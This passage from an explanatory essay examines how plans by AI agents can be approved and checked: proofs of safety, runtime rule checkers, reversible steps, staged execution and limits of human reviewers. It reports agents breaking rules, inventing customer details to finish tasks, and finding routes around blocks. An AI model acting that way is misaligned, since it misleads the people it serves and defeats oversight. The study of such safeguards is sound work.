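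| How the program reacts to volume | It sold faster as others traded more | Yes, from the 9% rule |
| How many contracts fast traders will hold | Never more than 6,000 in total | Only roughly, because traders are anonymous |
| How the sale spreads to other markets | Traders bought E-Minis and sold shares | The mechanism, but not the amount |
| When other firms' programs will stop | Many stopped at about the same time | No, because every firm chooses its own limits |
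| Which orders are genuine | Some were Sarao's | No |

The information in the top two rows was enough to make the plan look risky. The fund could also have managed without the information in the other rows by telling the program to stop if the price fell by more than, say, 1% in five minutes. That limit would have worked without any prediction of what high-frequency traders would do, because it depends only on the price. But a fund that stops selling keeps the risk it wanted to get rid of.

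### Building a model anyway

The gaps in the table don't make modelling useless. They suggest building the model in a different order from a parts list.

The modeller would start with losses, as in STPA. If they ask who could be hurt, instead of starting from the fund's selling program, they will think of ordinary investors whose shares sold for a penny as well as losses to the fund, such as a bad price.

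The system model then needs to include the other controllers and the shared resources. In the fund's case, the controllers include the exchange, the high-frequency traders and the firms that trade shares, and the shared resource is the supply of willing buyers. A company reorganising a hospital would list the ambulance service, the night staff and the beds. In the laptop example, the storage company would have been the only outside controller.

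The modeller then writes every assumption in a form that a person or program can check while the plan runs. For example, "the waiting buy orders near the current price cover at least ten minutes of our selling" can be checked every second, while "the market can absorb this sale" is too vague to check. Rushby suggests monitoring assumptions and, when one turns out to be false, treating the part responsible as failed. The check also has to trigger an action, such as slowing down the sale, and do so in time. A person might have reacted during the 3% fall, which took four minutes, but not in the 15 seconds after it.

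Some assumptions can't be checked and belong on a list of unknowns. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to rate ignorance as low, medium or high for each requirement, with rules for combining the ratings. If the combined rating is too high, engineers replace a poorly understood component with a simpler one that they understand better. The fund had a similar option, because a large seller can hire an intermediary to arrange a *block trade*, one sale negotiated outside the ordinary flow of orders. The fund would then need to know about one firm's willingness to buy instead of everyone's. The intermediary might still have to resell the contracts, though, and would then face the same uncertainty about other buyers.

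A list of unknowns leaves out any that nobody thought of, like Rushby's missing property S. But an approver can use it to see which parts of the plan rest on guesses.

### Proving a plan safe

Some researchers want to go much further and require a mathematical proof that an AI system's plan is safe before anyone carries it out. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version of this idea with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

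The specification could be a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Since nobody is sure which world model is right, the proof could cover a whole set of them. A plan would then pass if, for every model in the set,

P(harm, given the plan) ≤ P(harm, given no action) + ε

where ε is the extra risk that people have agreed to accept. This is a demanding form of whole-plan approval.

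Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to make this practical, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which lets nothing through without a proof.

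The programme has since changed direction. *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, gives two reasons. First, AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training special models to building software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) had already said it expected many of the abilities it had meant to develop to arrive soon without its help. Second, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in 2027.

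Software suits this kind of proof better than markets do. A program's text gives an exact description of what it should do, and engineers choose what it connects to. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which small, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. She says ARIA turned to cybersecurity because of the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks and the chance of quick progress. She doesn't give the difficulty of modelling the open world as a reason, but the choice does take the programme back towards systems with known parts.

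Critics of guaranteed safety object that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. If the model leaves out how buyers react, a verifier can approve the sale of 75,000 contracts without any mistake in the proof. Checking the plan against more models helps, but if every buyer leaves in one of them, no large sale can pass. So the proof is reliable only if someone judges well which models are too far-fetched to include.

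One reply is that a model doesn't have to be complete if it errs on the side of caution. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes without predicting which lorries will cross it. This works when the things left out can only make the plan safer than the model predicts. That is much harder to ensure when other people respond to the plan, because a response that helps in one situation can hurt in another, as the firms' precautionary pauses did on 6 May.

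Part of Ammann's answer is to accept the point. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to examine those closely. This improves on a plan whose assumptions nobody has written down. The programme also aims to develop tools that keep comparing events with the world model and report signs that the model is wrong, and systems with a backup controller that can take over. These help if the signs appear before the harm is permanent and the backup has a safe action available. In the laptop example, the tools would have found no mismatch until the photographs were gone.

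For subjects such as epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, the programme has a more modest goal. Ammann describes making scientific models easier to audit and combine, and says this may require checking that they are consistent instead of proving that they are correct. A consistent model of a fishery, for example, can still be inaccurate.

### Which effects have to count?

Long before anyone proposed proofs about AI plans, governments had to decide how much of the open world a review should cover. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. They must consider any harm, but the law doesn't forbid harmful projects.

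Environmental effects can add up, like small purchases under a spending limit. Ten farms that each take 3% of a river's summer flow together remove 30%. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said that when an agency is considering several proposals at once whose effects on a region add up, it must consider those effects together. Federal regulations from 1978 also required agencies to count the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who took them. The government withdrew those regulations in 2025.

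In May of that year, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's environmental review ran to more than 3,600 pages, but it did not fully analyse the drilling the railway might encourage or the effects of refining the oil far away. An appeals court had ruled that it should have.

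All eight justices who took part sided with the board, but for different reasons. The majority held that the law didn't require the board to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, even if those effects were foreseeable. It also told courts to defer to agencies on where to draw such lines. An agency may still have to consider how its own project's effects travel, as when pollution runs down a river. The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what other companies would do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision.

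The narrower reason is close to Leveson's rule, because it limits the review to what the reviewer can control. But Leveson also wants someone above the individual designers to take charge of the larger hazard. After *Seven County*, one agency can review the railway and others the wells and refineries, and nobody may be required to add up the effects. Still, the majority's concern was reasonable, because reviews had grown so long that they were delaying or stopping useful projects, and a review that followed every foreseeable effect would never finish.

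A year earlier, Britain's Supreme Court had reached a different conclusion. In the *Finch* case (2024), it ruled three to two that Surrey County Council should have considered the emissions from burning the oil from new wells before it allowed a company to drill them. The majority reasoned that somebody was certain to burn the oil. One case concerned wells and the other a railway, and the two countries have different laws. But in both, the judges had to decide whether a reviewer must count a foreseeable effect that other people would cause, and better forecasts would not have settled that question.

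## How can approval be arranged to catch harmful interactions?

Nobody can foresee every effect of a plan, but people can choose when to judge it, what to judge it against, and how much its steps can affect one another. The website that needs two of its four servers is a good test of these choices, because three updates that are each harmless on their own can together take it down.

### Judging the whole plan in advance

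In whole-plan approval, somebody writes down constraints on the whole system, such as "at least two servers must be running". The reviewer then goes through the plan in order, works out the state after each action and checks it against every constraint. The reviewer would therefore reject three overlapping updates before any server goes offline. In principle the method can catch every kind of interaction, including those caused by shared resources or bad ordering, but only if the reviewer's model includes the relevant connections. A reviewer who doesn't know which servers a power feed supplies may approve a plan to switch it off, even if that would leave fewer than two servers running.

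Reviewers can also misjudge a plan whose flaws are in plain sight. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people recruited online an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both and some neither. The share of correct results in three of the tasks depended on where the mistake was:

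| Task | Could change nothing | Could correct actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Good plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Good plan, badly carried out | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The flawed plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. Only people who could edit the plan got this task right, and most of them still failed. When the plan was already good, editing it made the results worse. In the last task, the agent tended to choose a trip that didn't match the request, and editing the plan could do little to prevent that.

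He and colleagues also scored how well people's trust in a plan matched its quality. Scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the three good plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the three imperfect ones, which suggests that many people trusted the imperfect plans because they looked plausible. None of these plans was dangerous because of a combination of steps, so the experiment doesn't provide the missing comparison between step approval and whole-plan approval. Still, people who see a whole plan may not notice what is wrong with it.

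Whole-plan approval also requires the agent to know its actions in advance. An agent investigating why a website is down can't know them, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers set limits before they hand over a task, for example by ruling out certain code libraries. These limits cover unplanned actions, but something has to enforce them.

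### Checking each step against the record

A reviewer who counts the servers already offline will refuse the third update. Software can keep many such counts at once, and more reliably than a person. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of this kind, which was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The program records every action the agent takes, the result, and relevant facts from the company's database. When the agent proposes an action, the program checks whether the record would still obey the rules with that action added. If it wouldn't, the agent has to propose something else.

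One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order, and to confirm that the order belongs to that customer. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The program reads the payment method from the database, so a persuasive customer can't change the result.

The program raised the rate at which agents followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The share of tasks they completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent obeyed the rules, so some of this gain may come from tasks that the agents had previously finished by breaking them. Compliance was also measured only against the rules that somebody had written.

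Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, explain why a checker needs such a record. If two histories look the same to the checker, but the next action is safe after one and harmful after the other, the checker can't reliably decide whether to allow it. Their example is an agent that reads logs from a failing system, summarises them and sends the summary to colleagues. If the logs contain a secret access key, the message may reveal it, and a checker that sees only the message can't always tell where its contents came from.

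### Rules that no approval can override

A reviewer can approve something by mistake, so some rules should hold even for approved actions. The electrical cabinet has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens, whatever the inspectors decided. The website could have a program that blocks any server shutdown when only two servers are running. This would also catch a clash between two separate plans, such as an agent's updates and a colleague's repair. But the program can only block shutdown commands that pass through it, so it wouldn't stop an electrician from switching off the power feed.

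*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a simple language for such rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what condition to check and what to do if the check fails. In tests it prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, and it added milliseconds of delay. Somebody still has to write the rules, and *ProbGuard* (2025) is meant to reduce that work. It estimates from earlier runs how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, so it can step in before a violation. In its most protective reported setting, it cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, from about 41% without monitoring. Settings that prevent more harm tend to stop the agent from finishing some tasks.

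Blocking an unsafe action does not ensure that the agent finds a safe one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on simulated airline and shop tasks. Another copy of the same model reviewed each action and could reject it. In one setting the reviewer intercepted 94% of rule-breaking actions. Yet in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks, and the extra checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text processing.

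Many of the remaining violations involved invented customer details. In one run without a reviewer, a customer didn't want to give her name, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the run counted as a success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites these results and concludes that no current system reliably turns the blocking of unsafe actions into safe completion of tasks at scale.

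Kamath and colleagues got much better results on the same benchmark, probably for two reasons. Their program checks actions against the database and the whole record, while Sah and colleagues' reviewer applied its rules turn by turn without a lasting record. Kamath and colleagues also tested stronger models. Sah and colleagues' agents completed fewer than 30% of the tasks in every setting, even when safety didn't count, so no safeguard could have produced many safe successes.

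### Weakening the connections

The remedies so far look for harmful interactions. *Decoupling* makes them less likely, by reducing how much one part can affect another. The server plan could use any of four forms:

- Isolation: the agent's password works on one server only.
- Slack: the website has six servers, so three can be offline.
- Time gaps: the agent updates one server a day.
- Reversible steps: the agent keeps the old version, so that it can restore a server quickly.

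Isolating steps from one another greatly reduces the work of checking a plan. Suppose a plan has 12 steps and any group of them might interact. There are 2¹² − 1, or 4,095, groups to check, counting single steps. If engineers divide the steps into four sets of three that can't affect one another, each set has 2³ − 1, or 7, groups, for a total of 28. In Spera's terms, no rule needs capabilities from two different sets, so checking each set separately is enough.

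Reversible steps have a different advantage in that people don't have to foresee what will go wrong. Dulac and colleagues note that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. A spare copy would have kept the woman with the full laptop from losing her photographs, whatever led to the deletion.

Several recent proposals give agents ways to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) works out in advance how to undo an action, so that a reviewer can inspect the recovery steps before approving the action. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state of the system before any destructive action, but points out that this can't undo sent emails or requests to other companies' systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and notes that ways to undo outside effects such as payments are rarer still.

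*Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests measuring how reversible a task is by the share of the agent's tools whose effects it can undo. People can calculate this share before the work begins, but it is only a rough guide because it ignores how much damage each tool can do. An agent with ten tools would score 90% even if its one irreversible tool permanently deleted databases.

Whether a step is reversible can also depend on other steps. Until the agent cancelled the cloud storage, the woman could have undone the deletion of the photographs on her laptop by downloading them again. To catch the problem, whoever approved the cancellation would have had to notice that it made the earlier deletion permanent. So a reviewer who relies on undoing steps needs to record which earlier ones can still be undone.

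All four forms have drawbacks. Six servers cost 50% more than four. Updating one server a day takes three days instead of an afternoon. Preventing an agent from reaching both the customer records and the company's email stops it from leaking the records by email, but also from answering customers' questions by email. Dulac and colleagues explain that engineers choose tightly coupled designs because these often do more and work more efficiently. Much of an AI agent's value comes from connecting things that people used to connect by hand.

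### Stopping to look

In staged execution, an agent carries out part of a plan and stops so that somebody can see the results before it continues. This can reveal interactions nobody had thought of. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. If they had serviced one engine and tested it before touching the others, the mistake would probably have affected only that engine.

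Chen and colleagues apply a version of this to agents. Their system, Cordon, makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages. When the agent finishes, Cordon examines the whole run, including which information went into each message, and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a run takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of its constraints.

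Such a system can judge the whole without a plan written in advance, because it examines what the agent has done. In a test of 45 risky tasks, agents without protection broke the rules in all of them. Chen and colleagues' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 before any harm, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon left performance on ordinary benchmarks about the same and cut the average time per task by about a quarter, not counting time spent waiting for approvals. Chen and colleagues chose the risky tasks and adapted the rival defences themselves, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

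Holding messages back is a problem when the agent needs a reply. An agent that has to ask a supplier for a price can't finish until the message goes out, so somebody has to divide the task and approve the parts separately. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it.

Where approval stops are placed matters as much as how many there are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action notifies people but gives them no control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences and requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent fell for manipulative web designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, but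 they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they became less aware of the manipulation.

Carrying out a plan in stages doesn't reveal dangers that appear late or all at once. A reviewer who took A offline and checked the website, then did the same with B, would have found it working both times, because the photographs didn't disappear until weeks after the agent had finished.

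### One body answerable for the whole

Separate plans can also interact, and a reviewer who sees only one of them can do little about it. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, of the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people made decisions about the ship's design and operation, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, unaware of how their decisions affected the others. Each decision could be reasonable in its own setting, so reviewing any one of them more carefully would not necessarily have revealed how they combined.

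The remedy is to make one person or organisation accountable for the constraints on the whole system and able to see every plan and stop any of them. For the website, this could be an engineer who approves every planned outage, whether an agent or a colleague requests it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. The paper adds that a person who approves actions needs an independent basis for judgement. An engineer who knows only what the agents report about their own work lacks that basis.

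Having a single answerable body catches clashes between plans and gives somebody a reason to look for them, but plans then have to wait for its review. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor can't review every decision of a large group of agents, so the agents' work has to reach the supervisor as summaries, with the hard cases passed up for a decision. But "updated three servers" would be an accurate summary of the plan that takes the website down, and it wouldn't alert the supervisor to the danger. A regulator with authority over a whole aircraft can also approve it without a complete account of one function, as happened with the 737 MAX. Nobody seems to have measured how much a single answerable body reduces harm from AI agents.

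### What can people judge?

People who favour whole-plan approval argue that no other kind fits the problem, because if the danger lies in a combination of steps, somebody has to consider the combination. Opponents reply that people can't do this for a long plan by a planner more capable than they are, and can check only small steps. The finding that participants trusted plausible but imperfect plans supports the opponents, especially since those plans were short and for everyday tasks.

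The evidence that people can check small steps is not much better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some programming experience worked with a coding agent on short tasks, each a single function with written requirements. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic tests, which participants knew covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

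Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. The second figure is a weak estimate because it comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, though, a long run of correct steps leaves people poorly prepared to spot an incorrect one.

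So neither side can assume that a careful reader will notice the problem. The supporters of whole-plan approval are still right that the plan has to be checked as a whole, but a person doesn't have to do this by reading it. A constraint such as "At least two servers must be running" is short enough for anyone to understand, and software can test a 500-step plan against it. People could focus on whether the constraints are right and complete, which is hard enough.

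Decoupling partly addresses the arguments both for and against whole-plan approval. If engineers divide a system into parts that can't affect one another, each part is small enough for a reviewer to judge as a whole. The reviewer also learns more from checking a single step, because the step can do harm only within its own part. Opponents of whole-plan approval need this separation, because without it a reviewer who judges a step correctly still learns little about the plan.

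Somebody still has to judge the whole system to decide whether its parts are separate. But engineers can do this once for many plans, with time to test their judgement, while a reviewer has to judge each new plan as it arrives. If the parts need a few connections, the engineers can list them and check each plan against the list, much as drug companies test a new drug against shared enzymes instead of against every other drug. A capable agent may find a connection the engineers missed, even without meaning any harm, because agents look for another route when something blocks them.

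Separating an agent from other systems makes it less capable, and the loss grows with the value of the connections. A company can easily keep an agent that tidies test data out of the production database. It is much harder to separate an agent that plans a hospital's schedule from the staff records, beds and operating theatres, because coordinating them is the agent's job. For that kind of work, people have to rely more on constraints on the whole system and on stopping before anything irreversible.

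### Safeguards interact too

All of these remedies, except the simplest kinds of decoupling, add a part to the system, and the new part can interact with the others. Dulac and colleagues point out that each barrier placed between the events in an accident is one more thing that can fail. At Überlingen, the onboard device and the controller gave conflicting instructions although neither had broken down.

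The same thing could happen to the website. Suppose one program keeps at least two servers running, and another takes any server offline if it lacks an urgent security update. When a new update comes out, all four servers lack it, so the programs conflict even though each is sensible on its own. Somebody has to decide in advance which has priority.

Sah and colleagues found signs of interactions between a reviewer, used as a safeguard, and the rest of the system. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs that went smoothly, 18.7% of runs in which the reviewer rejected an action, and 13.1% of runs with a technical error, such as a badly formed request. They succeeded in only 7.7% of runs with both a rejection and an error. Hard tasks may produce both kinds of trouble, so the combination may not have caused all of the drop. The system also accepted the last proposal if the reviewer rejected three in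 a row, so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but it makes the reviewer an unreliable safeguard.

Decoupling can also cause problems. If the agent updates one server a day, old and new versions of the software run side by side for several days and may store the same customer's data in different ways. A program that saves a copy before every deletion will also keep copies of personal records that a company has promised to erase.

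These examples are reasons to prefer removing a connection over adding a guard, where either would work. When a guard is necessary, engineers can include it in the control diagram and analyse it with STPA like any other controller. Its commands, such as "block" and "undo", can each be dangerous in some context. For instance, undoing an update to one server is harmless on the day of the update, but a week later it could destroy the orders customers have placed since.
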